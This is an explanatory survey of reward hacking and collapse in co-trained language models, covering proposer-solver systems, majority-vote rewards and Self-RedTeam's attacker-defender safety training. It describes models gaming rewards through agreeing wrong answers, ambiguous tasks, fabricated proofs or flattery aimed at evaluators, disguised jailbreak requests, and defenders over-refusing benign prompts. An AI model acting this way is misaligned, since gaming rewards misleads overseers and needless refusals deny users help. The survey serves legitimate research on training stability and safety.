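# Reward hacking between co-trained language models and whether adversarial rewards prevent collapse

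## Training language models on one another's output

Co-evolving training is a form of reinforcement learning in which developers update two or more language-model roles together, and each role's output affects the others' rewards or training data. In the most common setup, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The appeal is that a model that writes its own problems could in principle keep training for as long as the computing budget lasts, whereas ordinary training on reasoning needs many problems with known answers, which people have to write and check.

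Either role can raise its reward without doing its job, which researchers call reward hacking. A proposer may earn reward for problems that teach nothing, and a solver for wrong answers that score well. Learning then stalls or goes backwards, which much of the literature calls collapse. Researchers disagree about how to prevent it. Some use rewards that set the roles against each other, some add constraints to such rewards, some filter the training data before computing any reward, and some reward the roles jointly for results that outside evidence confirms.

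Most of the evidence is very new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI self-improvement from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them dated from 2026. The sampling favoured recent work, so this figure probably exaggerates the field's growth.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples answers to a prompt, and a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely.

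A score only means something against a baseline. If every answer earns 1, then 1 is nothing special. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and takes the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline. Each answer competes only with its peers from the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

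advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) spells out a scheme in which a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that question.

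### One round of Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a proposer-solver system that several later experiments reuse. One model both proposes and solves tasks, with a different prompt for each role, and a Python interpreter checks the tasks and answers. The researchers supplied a single starting task, a function that returns its input unchanged.

Each round begins with a prompt that shows the model a few earlier tasks and asks for a different one, consisting of a short program and an input. The interpreter runs the program. The system rejects the proposal if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky system packages, or gives different outputs on two runs, since a program with a random result has no single correct answer. Otherwise, the system stores the program, input and output. Because the interpreter produces the output, neither role can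 change the correct answer. A reward with this property is called a grounded reward.

The solver then sees part of the stored task. In one version, it gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that produces it. In a third, it gets half of a set of input-output pairs, with a short description, and must write a program that also handles the other half.

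The solver makes several attempts, and the fraction judged correct is the solve rate. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong but well-formed answer −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. The proposer, provided its task was valid, earns a difficulty reward:

- 1 − solve rate, if some attempts succeed and some fail
- 0, if every attempt succeeds or none does

With eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once and 0.125 for a task it gets right seven times. The zero reward for unsolved tasks is essential because the proposer would otherwise receive the full reward of 1 for impossible tasks, which are much easier to write than hard ones. Impossible tasks would also be useless to a solver trained with GRPO, because when every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero.

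The proposer's reward is highest at the lowest solve rate above zero, where the one success may be luck, although Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty. GRPO's advantages are largest on average when the solver succeeds half the time. Even when training works as intended, the proposer's highest-reward task is therefore not the one from which a solver trained with GRPO would learn most.

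At the end of the round, the system updates the shared weights using both roles' outputs at once. Absolute Zero does this with a method related to GRPO that compares each output with others from the same role and task type, rather than comparing answers to a single question.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4 with no human-written training tasks. It is less clear how much of such a gain comes from training the proposer. In a test on a general-purpose 7B model, Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer but did not train it. The average rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. In that one comparison, training only the solver produced 5.6 points of the 7.0-point gain.

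Other pairings follow the same pattern. A coder writes programs, and a tester writes tests the programs must pass. An attacker writes prompts to try to elicit harmful output from a defender, which learns to resist them. A generator writes answers, and an evaluator that is also being trained scores them.

The proposer and solver may be separate models or share weights, as they do in Absolute Zero and in the experiments in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026). In *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), they share only some of their weights. The main experiment trains four proposers and four solvers, each a small set of extra weights attached to the same frozen base model.

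### Adversarial, zero-sum and shared rewards

A reward structure is adversarial if one agent tends to gain when the other loses. Zero-sum is the exact case. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks defines it by costs that always add to zero, and any other constant total comes to the same thing. Under a shared reward the agents gain together. For example:

- Zero-sum: if an attack works, the attacker gets +1 and the defender −1; if it fails, the attacker gets −1 and the defender +1.
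- Shared: if the tester finds a real bug and the coder fixes it, both get +1; otherwise both get 0.

The difficulty reward comes very close to zero-sum. Suppose the solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is then the solve rate, the proposer's is one minus the solve rate, and the two add to 1. The exception is a solve rate of zero, where both get nothing. So the usual proposer-solver game is a zero-sum game with one hole in it, and designers cut the hole because full opposition would make impossible tasks the proposer's best move. (Absolute Zero's penalties for wrong answers make the total vary, but the two rewards still pull in opposite directions.)

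### Four meanings of collapse

Papers use "collapse" for at least four different events, and a training run can suffer one without the others.

The clearest sign of collapse is a lasting fall in accuracy, which researchers measure on problems with known answers that the proposer did not write. Pu and colleagues tested how well their model predicted the output of Python programs. It scored about 0.14 before training and below 0.01 after training in every run that admitted tasks without an execution check. Some of those runs trained the solver with a self-consistency reward, which scored an answer higher when more of the model's other answers to the same question agreed with it. Once all sixteen answers in a group agree, right or wrong, their rewards are equal and the GRPO advantage is zero, so the training signal no longer pushes the model back towards correct answers.

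Collapse can also mean that the tasks become less varied. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes proposers that converge on a few question templates which reliably satisfy the reward. One cause, according to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), is that a model sampling from itself keeps producing outputs it already assigns high probability, and seldom produces rare but demanding patterns.

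Variety is harder to measure than accuracy. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) compares the wording of 300 self-play problems and computes a Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of distinct items. The score would range from 1 for 300 copies of one problem to 300 for problems with nothing in common. The paper also records how close each problem is to its nearest neighbour. By both measures, the self-play problems were more varied than 300 from an existing data set, although the system removed duplicates from its store, which must have increased the variety. Wording is also a weak guide to variety, because a proposer can change the names and numbers but keep the template. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the problem it addresses "diversity illusion" and measures variety by skill instead.

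Training does not always narrow the range of problems a proposer writes. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), problems that the proposer wrote one at a time, with training updates in between, were visibly more varied than a set of 6,400 that the model wrote before training began.

Loss of variety in a model's output is distinct from loss of variety in its tasks. Output variety is usually measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split about 0.06. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes the standard calculation, which averages the entropy at each token over sampled answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps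 as it stopped exploring. Entropy can fall this way without a second agent, because training makes successful answers more likely and the alternatives rarer, which leaves the model fewer chances to find something better.

However, low entropy alone is weak evidence of failure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance varied so much across tasks that entropy was not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks. But more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

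Last, training can plateau, with performance neither improving nor getting worse. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods plateau even with large amounts of computing power. It tracks the cumulative solve rate, the share of problems solved so far, and fits a curve to estimate its upper limit.

The solve rate on the proposer's own tasks can't reveal a plateau of this kind, because the proposer sets the difficulty. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' single-model runs, the solve rate rose to near-perfect within 200 steps and stayed there because the model had settled on easy problems that it could reliably write and solve.

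### Before language models

Zhao and colleagues trace the proposer-solver idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another to answer. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, made the two agents explicit opponents. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. In the simplest version, the game is zero-sum and converges in theory, but that result assumes both players can adjust their behaviour directly instead of through a network's weights. The discriminator also learns from real data, which a model that trains on its own tasks lacks.

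Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, brought the proposer into reinforcement learning with two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice does something in a simulated world, such as opening a door and switching off a light. Bob must then undo it or, in another version, repeat it. Bob's reward falls with every step he takes. Alice's reward is proportional to how many more steps Bob takes than she does, with a minimum of zero. If she takes 5 steps and he takes 12, her reward is proportional to 7.

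This reward guards against impossible tasks in two ways. Alice has just carried out the task herself, so Bob can do it too, as long as actions can be reversed or the starting position restored. Her own steps also count against her, so her best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. For small, deterministic worlds, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in equilibrium Bob must know the quickest route between any two states. If he were slow on some route, Alice could gain reward by setting him that task, which would mean he could still improve.

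The argument describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches it. Another group had already called the scheme inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the analysis depended on a sudden jump in Bob's behaviour, which they thought unlikely in practice.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) showed that without such guards, an adversary rewarded only for an agent's failure has an incentive to build mazes whose goal nobody can reach. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent on the adversary's side and rewards the adversary with the difference between the two agents' scores, an estimate of regret. If the maze is impossible, both agents fail and the adversary gets nothing, so it gains only from mazes that its ally can solve and the learner cannot. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment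 Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later tested several fixes for the method's shortcomings, including bonuses for keeping the agents' entropy high.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that started from random play and trained only on games against itself. Within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, and it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a world-champion program. Researchers who use self-play in games often train against a mixture of opponents to stop agents from cycling through the same strategies or settling on narrow ones. But a player can't fake a win in these board games, because the rules fix the starting position, the legal moves and the score of the final position (−1, 0 or +1).

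*Vocabulary Dropout* hypothesizes that narrowing comes from a difference between games and language, and the obvious candidate is the rules. A proposer can set the solver any task that can be written as text. Absolute Zero's interpreter partly fills the role of chess rules by determining which answers are right, but it doesn't determine which tasks are worth solving. For questions that no program can check, even what counts as the right answer can be manipulated.

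## How agents exploit the reward and why training then collapses

Co-trained agents can earn reward without doing their job, in at least four ways. A solver can settle on answers that agree with one another but are wrong. A proposer can write tasks that are hard for reasons unrelated to skill. The two agents can settle on tasks they already find easy. Either agent can also learn to get higher scores from a model that judges its output, without producing better work.

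### Agreement without truth

A model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer. Self-consistency rewards rely on this, but on some questions the most common answer is wrong.

Suppose a solver answers a question 16 times, giving a wrong answer A ten times and the right answer B six times. In Pu and colleagues' version of the reward, each answer earns the share of the group that agrees with it, itself included. The mean reward is 0.531 and the standard deviation 0.121, which gives these GRPO advantages:

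| Answer | Times given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 10 | 0.625 | +0.77 |
| B (right) | 6 | 0.375 | −1.29 |

The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely. A trainer who knew the right answer would give B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. The advantages would then be −0.77 for A and +1.29 for B, the exact reverse of what the self-consistency reward produces on this question.

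The penalty on each remaining right answer grows as the majority grows. At 13 to 3, each right answer has an advantage of −2.08. Once all 16 answers agree, the training signal vanishes and the error persists. Even if B appears once by chance in a later group, its advantage is −3.87, so the next update makes it less likely again.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version for majority voting, where an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If the answer with the most votes at the start keeps its lead and every update raises its probability, the model ends up giving that answer every time. The proof depends heavily on these two assumptions, which He and colleagues also checked in training runs. In a related experiment, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded confidence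 instead of votes. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, it changed whether the preferred answer was correct.

A model can make its answers agree even more easily by ignoring the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a 3-billion-parameter model, trained by majority vote on science problems, that gave the final answer 0 to questions about a sugar solution and a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning had reached the correct answers, 68.4 grams and a formula for the wheel's top speed, but every attempt ended in 0 and so earned the full reward.

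Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that this behaviour is optimal under the reward, since a solver that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote and compared it with the same model trained on true answers. With two of the three training sets, both versions reached about the same peak accuracy on separate test problems. With the third, DAPO, which contains some 17,000 competition problems, the majority-vote model's accuracy rose at a similar pace at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the self-consistency reward. By then the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question.

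Stopping training early preserves the gains, but it requires knowing when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, but this needs a few of the labels the method was meant to avoid.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse by tuning five label-free rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Nearly every configuration eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the model failed depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total probability. When the reward was low average entropy, it padded its answers with repetition.

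Small, fixed problem sets were an exception. Over 600 steps, training by majority vote was stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. Accuracy on separate competition problems improved even when He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. They think this is because a model can memorize a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. That is little help in co-evolving training, where the proposer keeps supplying new questions.

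Labels from voting don't always deteriorate on larger sets. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the labels became more accurate over three rounds of training on an existing pool of unlabelled questions, even as the selected questions became harder. Other researchers have tried to make the vote safer. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute collapse to a "self-consistent illusion" that arises when the reward comes from a single view of the data. Their method compares answers across related questions and adds a teacher model that updates slowly. The teacher matters because a solver that answers 0 to everything also agrees with itself across related questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The paper concludes that such methods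 reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

### False difficulty

A difficulty reward doesn't depend on why the solver fails, so the proposer has several ways to make a task look harder than it is.

A question can be ambiguous. A solver asked how many days there are from Monday to Friday may answer four half the time and five the other half. The solve rate is then about 50% whichever answer the key contains, yet the question tests no skill. Programs can be ambiguous too. When Pu and colleagues admitted tasks without an execution check, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displayed decimals. A solver trained on such tasks either learns nothing or learns to guess which reading the key uses.

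The proposer can also supply a wrong answer key. In one of Pu and colleagues' variants, the proposer claims an answer to its own task and earns one minus the share of the solver's attempts that match the claim. If the claim is wrong and all eight of the solver's attempts are right, the measured solve rate is zero and the proposer earns the full reward of 1. Giving no reward when the measured solve rate is zero would block that case, but the proposer would still earn 0.875 if the solver made the same mistake in one of the eight attempts. If the solver's reward uses the same key, that mistake gets a positive advantage and the seven correct answers get negative ones.

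The proposer can also keep earning high rewards by making problems needlessly convoluted, adding steps without ever introducing a new idea. Suppose a solver performs a certain kind of step correctly 80% of the time. It will solve a problem that chains ten such steps about 11% of the time, so the proposer earns about 0.89. A short problem that requires a new idea, and that the solver gets right half the time, earns only 0.5. The long problem may still teach the solver to be careful.

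### Mutual ease

Mutual ease arises when both roles are rewarded for success and nothing outside the pair checks whether that success is worth anything. For example, a tester and a coder might both earn reward when the coder's program passes the tester's tests. Both would then earn it even if the tests only check whether the program returns something. Similarly, a proposer that earns reward when its tasks are solved has an incentive to write trivial tasks.

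Both agents can stop learning here without having learned anything false. Once all of the coder's programs pass, GRPO gives the coder no training signal. The reward gives the coder no incentive to handle unusual inputs and the tester no incentive to include them. Training plateaus while the pass rate looks excellent, much like the near-perfect solve rate in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' single-model runs.

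### Pleasing a learned evaluator

When no program can check an answer, developers often use a trained model, called a learned evaluator, to supply the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes such scores as a form of compression, because the evaluator reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can therefore get the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to write, training favours it. The survey also covers milder exploits, including long answers, flattery and an authoritative tone.

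Training the evaluator alongside the generator could in principle close these gaps, because the evaluator would be exposed to each new exploit. But Wang and colleagues argue that the two often develop the same blind spots. An evaluator that learns from the generator's latest answers needs outside evidence of which ones are bad, and without it may come to treat the exploit as normal.

Reward exploitation does not always lead to collapse. He et al. had a model write arithmetic expressions to reach a target number and then grade its own work. The grades became less accurate around step 200, which they attribute to the model exploiting its own grading. Grading accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and the model's true success rate rose throughout. Arithmetic is a favourable case, since checking an expression is much easier than finding one. Chen et al. rank evaluators by reliability,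 from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgement of itself, and find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement broadly follows that order.

### What a second learner adds

In ordinary reward hacking, one model exploits a reward on a fixed set of problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model stopped answering the DAPO questions properly, but the questions remained good. When two models are trained together, the tasks can deteriorate along with the answers.

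Suppose a proposer finds that ambiguous programs earn a high difficulty reward. GRPO makes such programs more likely, so more of them enter the solver's training pool. Under a self-consistency reward, the solver then learns a default answer that its attempts agree on. In systems like Absolute Zero, the proposer also sees earlier tasks as examples, so a pool full of ambiguous programs shifts the whole distribution of tasks further towards ambiguity.

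One might expect bad tasks to earn little reward and so have little influence. Pu and colleagues found the opposite under a self-consistency reward. Once the solver had settled on a shared wrong answer, corrupted tasks earned more reward than clean ones, because agreement is easiest where nothing in the task determines the answer. In their runs without an execution check, the gap between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy reached about 1, the largest possible value, within roughly 200 steps. (Filtering out the bad tasks beforehand kept the gap near zero.)

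A fixed set of good problems could correct drift in the generated tasks, but many of these systems have almost no such problems. Pu and colleagues' coding runs began with 32 starting tasks and a pool that could hold 16,384. The starting tasks would make up 0.2% of a full pool, and the system discards the oldest tasks first. To limit drift, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives its proposer a few human-written problems as examples and trains its solver on both human-written and generated problems of medium difficulty.

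Training can collapse without this feedback. Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues did not train a proposer in their majority-vote experiments, but their solvers still collapsed. Identifying the feedback therefore requires evidence from the tasks and labels as well as the solver's final accuracy.

### R-Zero: worsening labels over four rounds

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tracked both labels and accuracy. R-Zero starts a proposer and a solver from the same base model and trains them in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. It uses no outside problems and no program to check answers. The solver answers each proposed question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. The proposer earns:

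1 − 2 × |share of answers matching the label − 0.5|

The reward for a question is 1 when half the answers match the label and 0 when all of them do. The system then subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. Next, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match. Finally, the solver trains to reproduce the labels.

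So at most seven in ten answers support any label in the solver's training data, and only three in ten support some of them. The design is meant to select questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where a majority vote is least reliable. The formula also can't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones, because both can split the solver's answers.

Huang and colleagues had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, estimate how many labels were right in separate analyses. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

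| Round | Correct labels (GPT-4o) | Correct labels (Gemini) | Solver's average on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.57 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.52 |

R-Zero's labels got worse in every round, but its solver kept improving for three rounds. In the fourth, the solver's score fell by 2.6 points but was still about 4 points above where it began. This decline was much milder than the near-total failure in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs. That may be because R-Zero fixes the labels before each round of solver training, so the solver cannot raise its reward within a round just by switching to a constant answer.

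Part of the decline in label accuracy probably reflects harder questions. The solver from the end of round 1 scored 59% on round 1 questions and 47% on round 3 questions. But ambiguous questions would also lower the score, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from real difficulty. The graders can also be wrong, and their estimates differ by 8 to 14 points, so the decline in label accuracy is better established than its exact level.

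Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause of the fall in performance. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may reduce variety or amplify the model's biases. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after round 1, when 70.6% of its labels were right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still at its peak when only 48.8% were right. This comparison rules out a single accuracy threshold for all models, but wrong labels could still be the main cause, since a larger model may tolerate more of them.

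Removing the filter on agreement lowered the average maths score from 49.07 to 47.35 and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69. Huang and colleagues attribute the drops to ambiguous and badly posed questions. That is plausible, but the filter also removes questions that are too easy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguous and badly posed ones.

Results from other systems are mixed. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that estimated label accuracy in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. However, *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains vision-language models without outside data, reports that the average score rose from 50.7% before training to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. Performance therefore does not always decline by the fourth round, although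 five rounds is a short run.

### Where an adversarial reward could help or hurt

An adversarial reward should discourage agents from making tasks easy for each other. A proposer rewarded for difficulty gains little or nothing from tasks that the solver finds easy, and a tester rewarded only when a program fails has no reason to write tests that every program passes. An adversarial reward can also work against agreement that doesn't depend on the question. If R-Zero's solver gave one answer to everything, the proposer would get no reward and no questions would pass the filter. But this only removes the proposer's reward when the solver's answers all agree, and doesn't make the labels correct.

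The same reward could encourage the proposer to write problems that are hard only because they are flawed. A problem that is vague or has a wrong answer key gets the same reward as a demanding one with the same solve rate, and it is usually easier to write. Giving no reward for unsolved problems doesn't remove this incentive, because a lucky guess is enough to keep the solve rate above zero. Whether an adversarial reward prevents collapse or hastens it therefore depends on whether something else in the system can distinguish hard problems from flawed ones.

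## The case that adversarial rewards prevent collapse

Two agents can keep making each other's tasks easy because neither loses reward by doing so. A tester that shares the coder's reward for passing tests gains nothing by trying inputs that the coder's programs get wrong. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

If the tester instead earns +1 when a program fails and −1 when it passes, the easy tests no longer form an equilibrium with the faulty coder, because the tester can raise its reward from −1 to +1 by trying the tenth kind of input. The coder then loses reward until it fixes the fault, after which the tester has to look for another fault.

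The main argument for adversarial rewards is that when one agent takes a shortcut, its opponent can exploit it, so the pair can't settle into easy agreement. An exploit also stops earning reward once the opponent learns to counter it, whereas a flaw in a fixed reward function can be exploited for as long as training lasts.

Researchers usually write the contest as a min-max objective. For an attacker and a defender it is:

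min over attackers, max over defenders: E[r(prompt, response)]

The defender receives reward r and the attacker receives −r. Suppose they reach an equilibrium in which the defender's average reward, taken over the prompts and responses the two produce, is v. No other attacker can push this defender's average below v, even one it never met in training, because the equilibrium attacker would then gain by switching to that attacker's strategy. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how high v is and whether r measures the right thing.

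### The Self-RedTeam theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem about safety. Its system, Self-RedTeam, trains one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise its intent, or a benign request to make it look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. Each role first reasons in text that the other can't see, and a separate safety classifier judges the exchange.

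In the theorem, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1 and a safe reply earns between 0 and 1. If the two players are in a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward is also −1.
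3. A defender that refused every request would earn at least 0.
4. The defender would therefore gain by refusing everything, so the pair was not in equilibrium after all.

The second step extends the guarantee to prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. The third depends on Liu and colleagues' stated assumption that a refusal earns zero reward because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker must also be able to produce any prompt. The guarantee also depends on the reward model's accuracy, since an attacker can earn as much by exploiting the model's errors as by beating the defender.

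Even under these assumptions, a useless defender that refuses every prompt satisfies the theorem's conclusion. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their replies. For a model that samples, the argument only shows that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. If safe replies to some prompt earn 0.5, and the equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt, the defender could answer it unsafely a third of the time without breaking the equilibrium.

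The theorem doesn't carry over to a proposer and a solver, because a solver has no reply that is sure to earn reward, whereas a defender can always refuse. The purely adversarial game between proposer and solver therefore has an equilibrium in which the proposer asks only impossible questions.

Self-RedTeam's training reward is more complicated than the theorem's. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains k for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses k for doing the reverse. Refusing a benign prompt therefore earns h − k, while giving a harmful reply to one earns k − h. The proof still works if h is larger than k. If they were equal, both responses would earn zero.

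Two more reward terms are not zero-sum. Both roles earn reward for using the required format, and the attacker also earns reward for keeping the original request's intent (faithfulness). Liu and colleagues interpret these terms as constraints that limit the zero-sum game to strategies that follow the rules, with the extra rewards acting as penalties for breaking them. As the penalties grow without limit, the training objective becomes the constrained game. When the penalties are large but finite, the objective's solution stays close to that game's equilibrium.

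Contrary to this account, the theorem's proof needs adjusting before it applies to the constrained game. Liu and colleagues require, among other things, that the defender not refuse benign requests and that the attacker remain able to write benign prompts. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which breaks the first constraint, and an attacker that only ever sends one prompt, which breaks the second if that prompt is harmful. The proof should still work with a defender that refuses only harmful requests and an attacker that sends the damaging prompt whenever its starting request is harmful.

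### From an equilibrium to a training run

Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training converges to one. Training can fail to converge even in very simple games. In one such game, one player chooses a number x to make the product xy small, while the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players update simultaneously, using gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, x changes by −0.1y and y by +0.1x. Each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, so after 100 rounds the players are 64% further away than at the start. If they take turns instead, they circle the equilibrium without spiraling outward or reaching it.

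Language models are far more complicated than the two numbers in this example, and Self-RedTeam also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, which tends to damp such cycles. The example shows only that the players need not converge to an equilibrium, and experiments are needed to tell whether they do in practice.

In training, Self-RedTeam's defender came close to a 100% success rate at avoiding harmful replies, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the penalties were strong enough to push training towards the safe region. But this rate is measured against the attacker from the same run, and a weak attacker would produce the same figure. Outside attacks, such as the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak prompt collection, are a better test. Before training, the five models that Liu and colleagues used gave harmful replies to between 68% and 99% of these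 requests. After training, they still did so for between 21% and 54%. That is a large improvement, but the rate would be zero at the theorem's equilibrium.

An attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation succeeded against the three trained Qwen models 62% to 80% of the time, compared with 76% to 88% before training. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single prompt, so the game does not include such conversations, and even a true equilibrium would give no guarantee against them.

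### Training both sides or only one

The more direct evidence for opposition comes from comparing Self-RedTeam with versions that train only one role. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
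| Defender only | 51.4% | 9.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Both roles | 27.2% | 5.4% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus fine-tuning | 50.5% | 12.2% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Both roles, plus fine-tuning | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The harmful-reply columns cover disguised requests, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests over GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on ordinary requests preserves the general quality of the model's answers, which otherwise drops sharply. With or without this fine-tuning, training both roles reduced harmful replies more than training the defender alone, but the model answered slightly fewer benign prompts.

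The defender-only version reached near-perfect harmlessness on its own training prompts faster than the co-trained version, but did worse on new attacks. This result would be expected from a fixed set of attacks if the adversarial argument is right. However, the defender-only version apparently trained on plain requests, while the co-trained one also saw versions rewritten to disguise them, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of an attacker that learns from the benefit of seeing disguised requests. Training a defender against a frozen attacker would have separated the two.

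The attacker's results are more direct evidence about collapse. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, even though the starting requests varied. In co-training, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. A plausible explanation is that an attacker can exploit a fixed defender's weakness indefinitely, while a defender that learns soon makes the tactic ineffective. The attacker trained alone also became much less faithful to the original requests, even though it was rewarded for faithfulness.

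The theorem permits a defender that refuses too much, and some Llama runs moved in that direction despite the adversarial rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in both roles without hidden reasoning answered only 53% of the suspicious-looking benign prompts, down from 98% before training. The full method, with hidden reasoning and the extra fine-tuning, kept the figure at 94%.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, applied the same idea to teams of agents that message one another. They trained attackers and defenders as separate models, after teaching the attackers from about 4,000 examples. Attackers earned reward when the team's final output was unsafe. Defenders earned reward for safety and for solving their assigned task, so refusing everything would lose them the task reward. Attack success stayed below 20% against the trained teams but reached 38% against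 the alternatives, which were untrained models, models told to check their own inputs, and teams with an added inspector. This compares training with no training, so it provides little evidence about the effect of opposing rewards.

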